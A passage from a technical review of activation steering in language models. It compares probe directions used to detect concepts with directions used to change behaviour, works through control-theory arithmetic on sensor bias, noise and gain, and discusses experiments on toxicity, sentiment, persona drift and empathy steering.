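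The value of 0.12 may reflect the word lists more than the model. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" is on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the output vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The overlap could also explain why Galeone's group found similar values (0.12 to 0.20) in four models, and why training Gemma to follow instructions barely changed the value.

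Pushing the model's activations along the detection direction partly controlled its behaviour, reducing made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% without causing it to refuse any real questions.

Galeone and colleagues then turned the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested the result on 115 other questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 questions about real entities. It isn't clear that the rotation helped, because they didn't report results for either original direction on these questions. In the smaller test used to choose the angle, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave a refusal rate between 80% and 90%, a difference of only two questions out of 20 about invented entities.

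### One direction for JSON format

For output format, by contrast, the same direction both detected the behavior and changed it. When asked for JSON, Gemma-2-2B puts the answer inside a code block marked with three backticks. The group subtracted the output vector for the backticks from the one for an opening brace. Adding the resulting direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the code block from every answer, while none of 100 random directions did. The direction also separated activations that led to a code block from those that led to plain JSON.

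Galeone's group examined and rejected the idea, which this contrast might suggest, that a high cosine between the detector and the steering direction means a concept is easy to steer. For format, the cosine is 1 only because they used the same vector as both detector and steering direction. A difference of means for format was nearly perpendicular to that vector, although the behaviour was easy to steer.

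The result of the test would also depend on which detector the researcher picked, because a concept has many good ones. The two detection directions for invented entities had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. The angle doesn't determine the model's normal behaviour. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20, and without steering it refused every question about an invented entity.

Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the direction that steers also detects. The format direction had an AUROC of about 1, and the refusal direction about 0.7 for invented entities. Passing this check can't be a general requirement for steering, because Gemma-3's difference-of-means direction steered truthfulness despite an AUROC of 0.60. Their study covers only two behaviours, with 20 to 55 questions per condition in most experiments, so it can't establish why some directions both detect and steer.

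### Near-zero cosines for values

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, also found that detection and steering directions were almost perpendicular. They steered answers to climate questions towards four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the interests of future generations. For each value, they trained a probe and also calculated a persona direction by subtracting the average activation under a neutral prompt from the average under a prompt that gives the model a persona with that value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between a value's probe and its persona direction was between 0.01 and 0.09. The average absolute cosine between two random directions in the same space is 0.012.

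The group concludes that probes detect values but are "causally inert". However, the probe directions capture whether a question involves a value, while the persona directions capture how the model's state changes when it is told to emphasise that value. The two kinds of direction could therefore be perpendicular even if detecting and steering any single concept always required the same direction.

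The steering results also contradict the conclusion, because the probes steered Llama-3.2-3B about as well as the persona directions did. A judge model compared steered answers with unsteered ones. The score was how often the steered answer emphasized the intended value more, minus the average rate for the other three values, with ties counting as half. The probes scored 5.8 percentage points and the persona directions 5.9.

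Pan and colleagues achieved a larger improvement by correcting for overlap among the persona directions themselves. In the 3B model, directions for different values had cosines of 0.54 to 0.87 with each other, so a push towards one value was also a push towards the rest. If the matrix G contains these cosines and p lists the desired changes, the corrected strengths are G⁻¹·p. For two directions with a cosine of 0.8 and a requested change of 1 in the first reading only, the strengths are 2.78 and −2.22. The readings then change by

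2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1 and 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0

This correction raised the score from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from less emphasis on the other values, whose rate fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the rate for the intended value rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 1.0 to 3.4 points. Simply instructing the 3B model to emphasise the value scored 16.9 points, not significantly different from the corrected steering.

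The corrected direction works much like a filter, because the correction subtracts what the directions have in common. Filter-like directions can therefore be useful for steering when the operator wants to change one concept without changing others they have already identified.

### Predicting which concepts and layers can be steered

The model's own output may be a better guide to whether steering will work than a probe's accuracy or its angle to the steering direction. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) uses the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activation directly into next-token scores, as if it came from the last layer. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the correct answer has the highest score. Billa also steered at each layer with a difference of means and recorded the rise in the probability of a target word.

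In Gemma-2-2B, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to which layer to steer. Trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer on all five types of task, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The layer with the highest logit-lens score was the best layer to steer, or nearly as good, for four of the five types. Billa always steered with the difference of means, so these experiments compare layers and don't test probe weights as steering vectors.

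Billa built 25 sets of prompts to compare concepts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". In each of five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest logit-lens score and its largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91, based on 23 or 24 of the sets. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with a score near 0, which almost never responded to steering. Among the 9 to 14 concepts per model with a score above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. Across tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation fell to 0.18 and was not statistically significant.

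The logit-lens score failed to predict how well steering would work for odd and even numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was a fairly high 0.27, but steering raised the probability of "odd" by less than 0.01. When Billa converted the steering vector into token scores, more than 13,000 tokens ranked above "odd", so the vector was poorly aligned with the intended output in the fourth view's sense. It makes sense to check both the logit-lens score and the vector's own effect on the output before steering.

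Billa tested the method mainly on single-token answers, which makes it hard to apply to truthfulness. For refusal in Llama-3.2-1B, Billa measured how well the difference of means separated harmful from harmless requests. Across the eight layers tested, this separation correlated at 0.945 with the steering effect. This is compatible with the failure of the trained probes, because a probe can use any of thousands of dimensions to separate two groups, whereas this measure uses only the steering direction.

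### Choosing a write direction

The Fisher discriminant and the difference of means point in the same direction if the noise within each group is equally large in every direction. They also do if noise along the difference of means is uncorrelated with noise perpendicular to it, because there is then no shared noise to cancel. Neither condition seems to hold for truthfulness or sentiment in the models that Sadeghi and Becker tested. For a choice between specific tokens in the late layers, such as whether to open a code block, a direction built from output vectors can both detect the choice and steer it.

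When the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for changing it, a compromise between them may lose little detection accuracy. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, moving from λ = τ to λ = 10τ lowered the AUROC from 0.960 by less than 0.01, but raised the steering effect from 21% to 74% of the difference-of-means vector's effect. An operator who wants one vector for both detection and steering is therefore probably better off with a slightly less accurate probe. Causal probes are a similar compromise, because their weights are limited to directions that affect the output.

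This matters for methods such as LiSeCo and MERA, which use a probe's weights as the steering direction. Probe directions had a clear effect in most of the experiments, so these methods may still work. But a probe direction may change behaviour less than another direction would at the same level of side effects. The results for truthfulness suggest that this difference can be large.

A controller can also read with the probe's weights w and write along a separate unit vector v. To change the reading by e, it has to add

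a·v, with a = e/(w·v)

If the cosine between w and v is c, this push is 1/c times as long as the minimum-norm edit. It is two to four times as long for the cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, about eight times as long for a cosine of 0.12, and a hundred times as long for 0.01. When the cosine is that small, a slight error in w or v can also reverse its sign, which would make the controller push the wrong way. The probe could still help decide whether to steer, but its reading would not be a sound basis for calculating how much.

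Using the difference of means both to detect a concept and to change it avoids this problem but can make the reading much noisier. A-LQR and activation capping, both described under the second view, read along differences of means. If their readings separated the groups as poorly as those in Gemma-3-12B, with an AUROC of about 0.6, much of the measured error would be noise. Both methods worked well on other models, so the readings may be less noisy there.

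## How an error in the reading becomes an error in control

A controller that trusts a wrong reading moves the model to the wrong state, and a little algebra gives the size of the mistake. Let the concept state be a single number c, let c* be the value the operator wants, and let the probe return the reading

m = c + η

where η is the sensor error. The controller adds K(c* − m), a fraction K of the measured error. K is the gain, so K = 1 is full correction and K = 0 is none. The new state is c' = c + K(c* − c − η), which leaves a true error of

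c* − c' = (1 − K)(c* − c) + Kη

A higher gain removes more of the original error but adds more of the sensor error. At K = 1, the full sensor error replaces the original error.

The thermostat beside the heater reads 4 degrees too high. With the room at 15 degrees and the dial at 21, the reading is 19 and the measured error is 2. Full correction warms the room to 17, where the true error is 4. Half correction warms it to 16, where the true error is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. If the thermostat read 4 degrees too low instead, full correction would heat the room to 25, while half correction would stop at 20, which is closer to the target only because the weak correction happens to partly cancel the error in the reading.

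The formula assumes that a push moves the concept state by exactly the intended amount and that the sensor error stays the same afterwards. Neither assumption is safe in a language model. Concepts also have no agreed unit, so the algebra shows how errors pass through a controller but can't give their size in a particular model.

### Repeated and integral correction

Lowering the gain keeps out some of the sensor error only if the controller corrects once. If the thermostat repeatedly corrects half the measured error, the true error falls from 6 to 5, 4.5, 4.25 and so on towards 4, while the measured error falls from 2 to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on towards 0. With a constant sensor error η, repeated corrections at any gain between 0 and 2 bring the measured error towards zero and the true error towards η.

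Steering at several successive layers repeats this kind of correction, because the residual stream carries each edit forward to the next layer. Steering at a single layer is closer to the one-step case, because the activation there is newly computed at every token, though earlier steered tokens still influence it through attention.

Integral action, which pushes in proportion to the sum of past errors, ends at the same point. In the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) proves that a stable loop of this kind can settle only where the error is zero. If it settled anywhere else, the sum would keep growing, and so would the push. The proof also covers nonlinear systems, which makes integral action attractive for language models. But the error being summed is the target minus the reading, so the loop settles where the reading m equals the target c*, and the state is then c* −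 η.

Integral action removes a persistent offset in the controlled system, such as a draught that keeps a room cool, if the sensor measures the offset correctly. It can't remove a bias in the sensor, because the controller responds the same way to a biased reading of zero error as to a correct one. The steering literature is easy to misread on this point because it describes integral action as a cure for "bias" but means an offset in the system. Nguyen and colleagues write that the integral term of PID steering removes "residual bias", and Babu and colleagues use theirs against a persistent bias that arises when the steering goal conflicts with what the robot model learned in training.

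Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007) report in *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* that an ordinary feedback loop cannot bring a system with one input and one output to its target when there is both a bias in the sensor and an offset in the actuator. If only the sensor were biased, a controller could ignore the constant part of the reading and rely on a model of how far each push moves the state, but this approach would miss a constant offset in the actuator. Steering probably has both problems, since the effect of a given push varies from text to text.

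### Disturbances and sensor errors

Control engineers have a general form of this result. Åström and Murray consider a process that multiplies its input by P and a controller that multiplies the measured error by C. A disturbance d pushes the process off course, and a sensor error n corrupts the measurement. For a target r, the target minus the true state is

r/(1 + PC) − P·d/(1 + PC) + PC·n/(1 + PC)

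The gain K corresponds to PC/(1 + PC), and 1 − K corresponds to 1/(1 + PC). In the textbook, P and C depend on how fast the signals vary, but for constant signals they are ordinary numbers. The table sets P to 1. Its last column shows the effect of the sensor error on the reading, calculated with another formula from Åström's slides.

| Controller strength C | Share of a disturbance that remains | Share of the sensor error that enters the state | Share of the sensor error still visible in the reading |
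| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 99% | 1% |

Strong feedback almost eliminates the effect of disturbances, but it passes almost all of the sensor error into the state, and little of that error shows in the reading. With a feedback gain of C = 99, a sensor error of 4 shifts the state by 3.96 but the reading by only 0.04. A reading that stays on target is therefore evidence that the controller works, not that the sensor is accurate.

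Engineers usually give a feedback loop high gain for slow signals and low gain for fast ones. Fast noise in the measurement then has little effect on the state, but a constant sensor error shifts it by nearly the full size of the error. *Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on PID control, also covers filters that smooth the measurement before it reaches the controller. These reduce fast noise further but don't reduce a constant error.

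### The best gain for a noisy reading

Noise differs from bias because it varies unpredictably and averages to zero. Let E be the mean squared true error before correction, and let the noise have variance σ² and be independent of the true error. The product of the two then averages to zero, and the mean squared error after correction is

(1 − K)²·E + K²·σ²

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the best gain and the error that remains with it:

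K = E/(E + σ²), remaining error = E·σ²/(E + σ²)

For E = 4 and σ² = 1, the best gain is 0.8.

| Gain | Left over from the original error | Added by noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Here, correcting the full measured error is only slightly worse than using the best gain. But when the readings are noisy enough that σ² exceeds E, it leaves the state worse on average than no correction. In general, a correction helps only if its gain is below twice the best value.

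The best gain, E/(E + σ²), is closely related to reliability. If the target is the average state, E is the variance of the states, so the gain is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from real differences between states. The generalizability coefficient that Noël used for rankings of models has the same form.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking aircraft and ships, uses this ratio to combine a prediction with a measurement. For steering, the prediction could be the average state μ of inputs like the current one. With R for the reliability, the best estimate of the current state is μ + R(m − μ), and moving that estimate to the target takes a push of

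(c* − μ) − R(m − μ)

The first part is the constant push of the first view, and the second part adjusts that push to the individual reading. The pushes below use the earlier readings of −3 and +1, an average of −1 and a target of +1.

| Reliability R | Push for the reading −3 | Push for the reading +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |

The choice between the first two views depends partly on how reliable the readings are. Full correction of each input is justified if the readings are perfect, but the group average is the best guide if they are worthless.

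E and the best gain can be estimated roughly from a probe's AUROC. Suppose half the inputs have the concept and half lack it, the target is the state of those that have it, and all variation within each half is normally distributed noise with variance 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0.96, such as the better truthfulness probes in Sadeghi and Becker's study, then has E = 3.1 and a best gain of 0.75. The difference of means in Gemma-3-12B had an AUROC of 0.60, which gives E = 0.064 and a best gain of 0.06. In that case, full correction would leave about 16 times the mean squared error of doing nothing. Some of the variation within each half is surely real rather than noise, so the true best gains are probably higher.

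Unlike a thermometer, a probe gives exactly the same number when it reads the same activation twice, so a controller can't average out the noise by measuring again. It has to average over tokens, as Eshraghi's controller does with its running error, but neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, so their noise may be correlated. If the correlation between every pair of readings is 0.5, averaging ten readings reduces the variance only from 1 to 0.55, and no number of readings brings it below 0.5.

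Training the probe adds a further error that averaging over tokens cannot remove. If the weights are off by a vector δ, every reading is off by δ·h. *RAPTOR* (2026), which presents a method for fitting logistic probes, warns that steering becomes unreliable when the concept vector is noisy or brittle. It therefore calls for probes that are stable as well as accurate, so that small changes to the training data yield nearly the same direction. When the same weights also serve as the write direction, an error in them also changes the direction of the push.

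Noise affects the terms of a PID controller unequally. The derivative term uses the difference between two successive readings, and if their noise is independent, the noise in the difference has twice the variance of the noise in either reading. If the concept changes by 0.1 per step and the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1, the difference contains a signal of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Babu and colleagues chose conservative gains for their robot controller partly for this reason. High gains can also make a loop less stable, according to lecture notes from MIT's *Dynamic System Modeling and Control Design*.

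### Wrong readings and wrong pushes

So far, the push has always gone in the right direction. With two dimensions, the error in reading can differ from the error in writing. Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on the first entry of an activation, and the second is a nuisance variable. The probe has weights (0.8, 0.6), so its reading depends on both entries. The operator wants the first entry to be 1. An activation of (1, 0) would have a reading of 0.8, so the operator sets the target reading to 0.8.

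The current activation is (−1, 2), and its first entry is 2 short of the true target. Its reading is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.4, and the target reading is 0.8, so the measured error is 0.4. The smallest correction that removes this measured error adds 0.4·(0.8, 0.6) = (0.32, 0.24) and gives (−0.68, 2.24). The reading is now 0.8, but the first entry is still 1.68 short.

We can repair the faults one at a time to find out how much of this comes from each. A correct sensor reads only the first entry, with a target of 1, and a correct push changes only that entry.

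| Read direction | Write direction | Activation after the edit | Measured error | True error | Change in the nuisance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.68, 2.24) | 0 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 2) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 3.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A faulty reading leaves the concept in the wrong state, even with the best possible push. A faulty write direction lets the concept reach its target but also causes an unrelated change, which in text might be a more formal tone. The measured error is zero in all four rows, so the controller can't distinguish them.

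The 1.5 in the second row is the sensor error from the formula. The nuisance adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the reading, and each unit of the concept adds 0.8, so the sensor overstates the concept by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. The same probe can produce other failures on other inputs, even with the correct write direction. The activation (−1, −2) also needs a push of 2 but receives 3.5 and ends 1.5 past the target. The activation (1, 2) needs no push, but its reading is 2, so the controller lowers its first entry to −0.5.

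Experiments often report only that a direction detected a concept but failed to control it, which doesn't show why it failed. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) cites two such cases. Roy and colleagues found that probe directions could detect signals related to hallucination but failed to correct it, and Basu and colleagues examined a similar gap in clinical triage. In the hallucination case, either the probe detected something that merely accompanies hallucination, or it detected the right signal but its weights were a poor direction for steering. Keeping the same probe but steering along a different direction would help distinguish these explanations. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* makes a similar comparison in models that write code, steering along the direction that detects whether a program will pass its tests and along one optimised to make the tokens of a reference solution more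 probable.

### How readings fail

The table lists six ways a reading can fail and how each affects a controller that tries to raise a concept to a target. These effects follow from the formula and the example above. The last column gives results from experiments on models.

| Route | What happens to the reading | Effect on steering | Evidence from models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | It is too high or too low by the same amount for every input | Too little steering everywhere, or too much | Marshall and colleagues got gibberish from one model by ablating to zero, and coherent text by measuring from a reference point |
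| Wrong scale | It changes by more or less than the concept does | Too little or too much, in proportion to the target | None that isolates the scale |
| Nuisance | It changes with another attribute | Pushes on the wrong inputs, and unrelated change if the probe's weights are also the write direction | Klein measured the shift in readings; the wrong push is an inference |
| Noise | It varies unpredictably between inputs | Too much on some inputs and too little on others | Gemma-3-12B's weakly separating directions suggest noise but don't measure it |
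| Changed texts | Its zero point or scale differs from that of the calibration texts | Pushes on inputs that were behaving normally, or none where one is needed | Thresholds set in English register errors for normal behaviour in other languages |
| Edited activations | It rises because of the push itself | Too little | Park and colleagues found less of the concept in steered activations than in natural ones with the same reading |

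A scale error is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect AUROC. If the reading rises by 2 for each unit of the concept, a controller with a target of 1 stops when the concept reaches 0.5. If the reading rises by only 0.5, the controller continues until the concept reaches 2.

Higher gain makes the result more sensitive to errors in the sensor. *Feedback systems and their effects*, a set of notes on control, gives the response of a loop to its target as DG/(1 + DGH), where D is the controller, G the process and H the sensor's scale. With DG = 99 and H = 1, the state reaches 99% of the target. This figure rises by only 0.1 percentage points if the process becomes 10% stronger, but falls to 90% if the sensor's scale increases by 10%. The notes recommend stable, robust sensors because strong feedback makes up for an unpredictable process but leaves the result almost entirely dependent on the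 sensor.

A scale error can also make repeated correction unstable. Suppose the target is 0, the state is 1, the reading is three times the state and the gain is 0.8. The first correction is −2.4, which takes the state to −1.4. The next takes it to 1.96, and the swings keep growing. The state settles only if the gain multiplied by the scale is between 0 and 2, so a gain that worked on one kind of text can fail on another where the scale is different.

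When the kind of text changes, the readings usually have both a bias and a scale error. Suppose the raw readings had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 during calibration, and the controller reports each reading in standard deviations from that mean. On a new kind of text, the raw readings have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 4, although the concept is no stronger. A typical activation from the new texts then reads 1.5 instead of 0, and one that is a standard deviation above the new mean reads 3.5 instead of 1. With a target of 0, the controller pushes both much too hard.

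### Readings on edited activations

The last route differs from the others because the controller causes the sensor error. If a method reads and writes along the same unit direction, a push of size a raises the reading by a, whatever it does to the concept. Let g be the share of that rise that is real, so that the concept itself rises by g·a. The sensor error then grows from η to η + (1 − g)·a. Full correction brings the measured error to zero and leaves a true error of

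(1 − g)(c* − c) + gη

This is the original formula with g in place of K. If the sensor is accurate (η = 0) and the concept is 2 short of its target, a g of 0.25 raises the concept by 0.5 and leaves it 1.5 short. A low gain would have the same effect at first, but the controller could make up for it by correcting again. When g is low, the controller makes no further correction because the reading is already on target.

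The two-dimensional example shows this effect too. Pushing along the probe's weights raised the reading by 0.4, which corresponds to 0.5 units of the concept, but the first entry rose by only 0.32. So g is 0.32/0.5 = 0.64, and the formula gives 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 1.5 = 1.68, as before. The true error is 0.18 larger than with the correct write direction because part of the rise in the reading came from an increase in the nuisance, not the concept.

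When a controller acts at many layers, this problem arises at every layer after the first. A-LQR, the controller of Skifstad and colleagues, takes each new reading from an activation that already includes the earlier pushes. Measuring again avoids the double correction that vectors calculated from unedited runs can cause, but it accounts for the earlier pushes correctly only if g is close to 1. Otherwise, ignoring those pushes leads to too much steering, and counting them in full leads to too little.

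The same problem can affect the evaluation of steering. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) studies how models represent the difficulty of a task on Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scale whose highest level is "Create". Its steering vector v is the difference between the mean activations for the highest level and a lower one. To test whether the model uses this direction, the experiment measures the change in the level that a probe predicts. But if the probe is applied at a later layer with weights w, the residual stream carries the edit a·v directly to that layer and shifts the probe's output by a·(w·v), even if no layer in between responds. A rise in the predicted level would therefore be weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

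Subtracting a·(w·v) from the later reading would leave only the response of the layers in between. Another option is a second probe at a later layer, with weights perpendicular to the write direction. Since w·v would be zero, its reading could change only if those layers turned the push into something else that the probe detects. Neither check shows that the text has changed, but both prevent the controller from counting its own push as success.

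A sensor outside the model avoids this route. In Babu and colleagues' robot experiments, for example, a push could change the reading only by moving the arm.

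## Experiments in which the reading moved and the behaviour did not follow

The text a model writes provides a similar outside check, but only once it is written. Researchers can steer until a reading reaches its target, then have a separate classifier, a judge model or a person assess the text. In five studies, the text at least sometimes failed to match the reading.

A gap between the reading and the behaviour has four possible explanations. The reading may be invalid, so that it rises even when the concept is absent. It may be valid on ordinary text, but the write direction may raise it without changing what the model does. Later layers or later tokens may compensate for the push. Or the behaviour may have changed in a way the outcome measure did not detect. An experiment that reads and writes along the same direction can't separate the first two explanations, because the push then raises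 the reading by arithmetic.

### A limit on the reading that didn't limit toxicity

LiSeCo, an early method of this kind, is meant to keep a model from writing toxic text. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, trained a linear probe at every layer on 30,000 online comments, half of which people had labelled toxic. The operator sets a limit p on the probe's probability of toxicity. If a layer exceeds the limit during generation, LiSeCo adds the minimum-norm correction that brings the probability back to p. The probe's probability therefore can't exceed p at any layer. If p also applied to the output as a toxicity rate, at most a fraction p of the finished texts would be toxic.

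To test this, Cheng's group had three models continue web texts by up to 50 tokens. A separate classifier, trained on tweets, labelled each continuation. The main results cover prompts that the unsteered model continued with toxic text.

| Model | Probe accuracy (average over layers) | Prompts | Rank correlation of probe and external scores | Toxic share stayed below p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
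| Mistral-7B | 86.0% | 37 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.2% | 25 | 0.20 | No |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 37 | 0.06 (not significant) | No |

The limit held only in the model whose probe scores agreed best with the external classifier. Accuracy on the labelled comments didn't predict this agreement, since Pythia had the most accurate probes and the worst agreement. With only three models, and accuracies that differ by less than four points, this isn't evidence that more accurate probes agree less. But it does show that a probe can be about 90% accurate on one kind of text and give an almost useless reading on another.

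The test is also hard to pass. With 37 texts, a single toxic one makes up 2.7%, which exceeds a limit of p = 0.01. A perfectly calibrated probe would keep the toxic share below p over all texts, but not necessarily over prompts chosen because the unsteered model had responded badly to them.

Some of the apparent control over Mistral may be damage to its text. In the one prompt for which Cheng and colleagues print every continuation, Mistral's output broke down into strings of quotation marks at p = 0.1 and p = 0.01, while the other two models stayed fluent. Such strings count as non-toxic even though the text is broken. Blind human ratings of naturalness also fell as p decreased, most visibly in Mistral. Perplexity would have been a poor way to detect such damage. It didn't correlate with the human ratings across 500 continuations, because a rival steering method often repeated the same few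 tokens, which makes text easy to predict and so lowers its perplexity.

Cheng's group attributes the failures to the reading: the probes learned toxicity only approximately and didn't fully generalise to new text. This is plausible, because the probes were trained on finished comments by people, but LiSeCo applies them to a model's unfinished sentences, in activations it has already edited at earlier layers. The design rules out one form of compensation by later layers, since pushing the probability back above p would trigger another correction. It can't rule out a wrong write direction, because the probe's weights are used for both reading and writing. The external classifier may also be wrong in places, and the human raters didn't check its labels because they judged only naturalness.

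Even so, the reading and the behaviour moved in the same direction. Lowering p reduced the share of toxic continuations, and at p = 0.01 Llama did about as well as its instruction-tuned version, which had received extensive further training. LiSeCo is a reasonable way to reduce toxicity, but the operator can't infer from p how much toxicity remains.

### Near-certain readings and mild text

*RAPTOR* uses far stricter targets in its steering tests. The probe's probability must be at least 0.9999 when steering towards a concept and at most 0.0001 when steering away from it. The concepts were factual accuracy, hate speech, sarcasm and the sentiment of film reviews. The probability reached its target in all 12,160 combinations of layer and prompt. The method guarantees this by solving the probe's equation for the push that hits the target, so a lower success rate would have meant a programming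 error.

The size of the push varied much more. The median was between 3.6 and 12.4, depending on the concept and direction, but the largest push was 249, in a late layer when steering away from hate speech. The training method penalises large weights, which helps to keep the direction stable but also increases the push needed to reach a given probability. Activations differ in scale between layers, so the largest push wasn't necessarily the most disruptive.

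The printed examples show that a probe probability of 0.9999 doesn't guarantee the intended change in the text. Steering towards hate speech turned a sentence about social media and misinformation into "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." A probe that responded to talk about social groups, hateful or not, could produce this result, though one example can't establish that. Sentiment steering worked better in the examples. Steering towards negative sentiment turned a favourable film review into a complaint about a mediocre thriller.

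A larger test used 100 neutral film prompts with three random seeds each. A judge model, given no information about how each text was produced, scored the strength of the intended sentiment from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Unsteered | GCS, another way to find the direction | RAPTOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strength of intended sentiment | 1.74 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| Overall steering success | 5.61 | 5.76 | 6.05 |

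RAPTOR's gain of 1.14 points is about an eighth of the scale. The average covers only the 160 of 300 cases in which the judge accepted every version as valid text. Output quality was high in these cases (7.91), so the weak effect isn't simply a result of incoherent writing. The second measure, steering success, is hard to trust because unsteered texts scored 5.61 on it.

GCS and RAPTOR used the same rule to set the push, yet GCS achieved only about a third of RAPTOR's gain. The same nominal probability can therefore go with different amounts of change in the text, depending on the direction. Each method uses one vector both to read the concept and to write it, so it is unclear whether the weaker direction is poor for reading or for writing.

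### A persona reading restored at one layer

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined how coding assistants' manner changes over long sessions. Asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, a typical assistant says it has no preferences. After hours of programming, it may choose Python. A judge model scored such answers from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant's usual manner).

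For Qwen 3 32B, the group also measured how far a session had shifted the projection on the Assistant Axis, the direction that Lu's group used for activation capping. They then added 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that shift back at layer 32, for every token. The projection recovered smoothly as they added more, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points. Across the four amounts, the rank correlation between projection and score was −0.80.

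With only four doses, the scores can fall in 24 possible orders, and four of those give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so chance alone would produce such a value one time in six. The experiment shows no sign that the behaviour recovered, but it is weak evidence that steering made it worse. Ding and colleagues limit their conclusion to this layer and these doses, and say they didn't check whether stronger steering made the text less fluent.

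The design can't exclude any of the four explanations. The recovered projection carries little information, because the push lies along the direction being read. The axis may also validly measure something else. It separates the default Assistant from roles such as a jester or a ghost, and an assistant that admits to liking Python isn't obviously playing a role. Compensation by later layers is also a plausible explanation, since Lu's group had to cap several neighbouring layers of this same model to get a useful effect.

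The outcome measure is also unreliable. When Ding's group had five judge models score drift in another model over 57 sessions, the average drift ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 points depending on the judge, so the judges disagreed even on its direction. They agreed better on which models drift more, but the steering test used only one judge.

In 23 other models, a reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the scores close to the maximum, so the judged behaviour can recover, at least in those models. However, the reminder states that the assistant has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to telling the model what the judge rewards. Nobody has measured whether the reminder also restores the projection.

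### Partial control of empathy

*Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026), a study of empathy, separates the explanations better because it tests its instruments before interpreting their results. It follows a scheme that distinguishes affective empathy (responding with warmth or shared feeling) from cognitive empathy (showing that one understands the other person's experience). For each kind, the direction is the difference between the mean activations for 100 counselling exchanges that score high under the scheme and 100 that score low.

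On new exchanges, every direction separated the two groups it was built from, with averages 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations apart. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83 to 0.95 if the readings are normally distributed. Jisun then steered three models by up to eight standard deviations, more than three times the gap between the groups. A classifier scored the replies for affective empathy from 0 to 2. For comparison, the table gives the natural gap, which is how much higher unsteered replies score on emotional prompts than on neutral ones.

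| Model | Gain from steering | Natural gap | Gain as a share of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

In Qwen, the reading and the behaviour moved together, though by very different amounts. The gain was specific to the direction, since twelve random directions of the same length raised the score by only 0.016 on average, and pushing along the cognitive direction didn't raise the affective score at all. In Llama, the effect appeared at only one of the two layers tested. In Gemma, tripling the push brought no further improvement, so the failure there wasn't due to too weak a push.

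It's less certain that a reader would notice the difference in Qwen. The classifier was trained on the same labelled data used to derive the direction, so it may measure emotional wording rather than empathy. GPT-4o's ratings as a judge also rose, but a second judge model's did not.

Steering along the cognitive direction had no measurable effect in any model, although it changed much of the text. Jisun shows that the outcome measure is too coarse to tell whether steering had no effect or the classifier missed it. The scale has three levels, but the classifier never assigned the middle one to any of 617 test texts. In 16 pairs of replies written to be equally warm but to differ in understanding, it scored the more understanding reply higher in only 11, which isn't significantly better than chance.

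The study also tried a different write direction, calculated from the model's own replies instead of the exchanges it had read. This direction had a cosine of only 0.13 to 0.20 with the cognitive reading direction, but it had no large effect on GPT-4o's scores either. A mix-up between read and write directions is therefore a less likely explanation, although the study tested only one alternative direction.

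### Two scores that disagree about length

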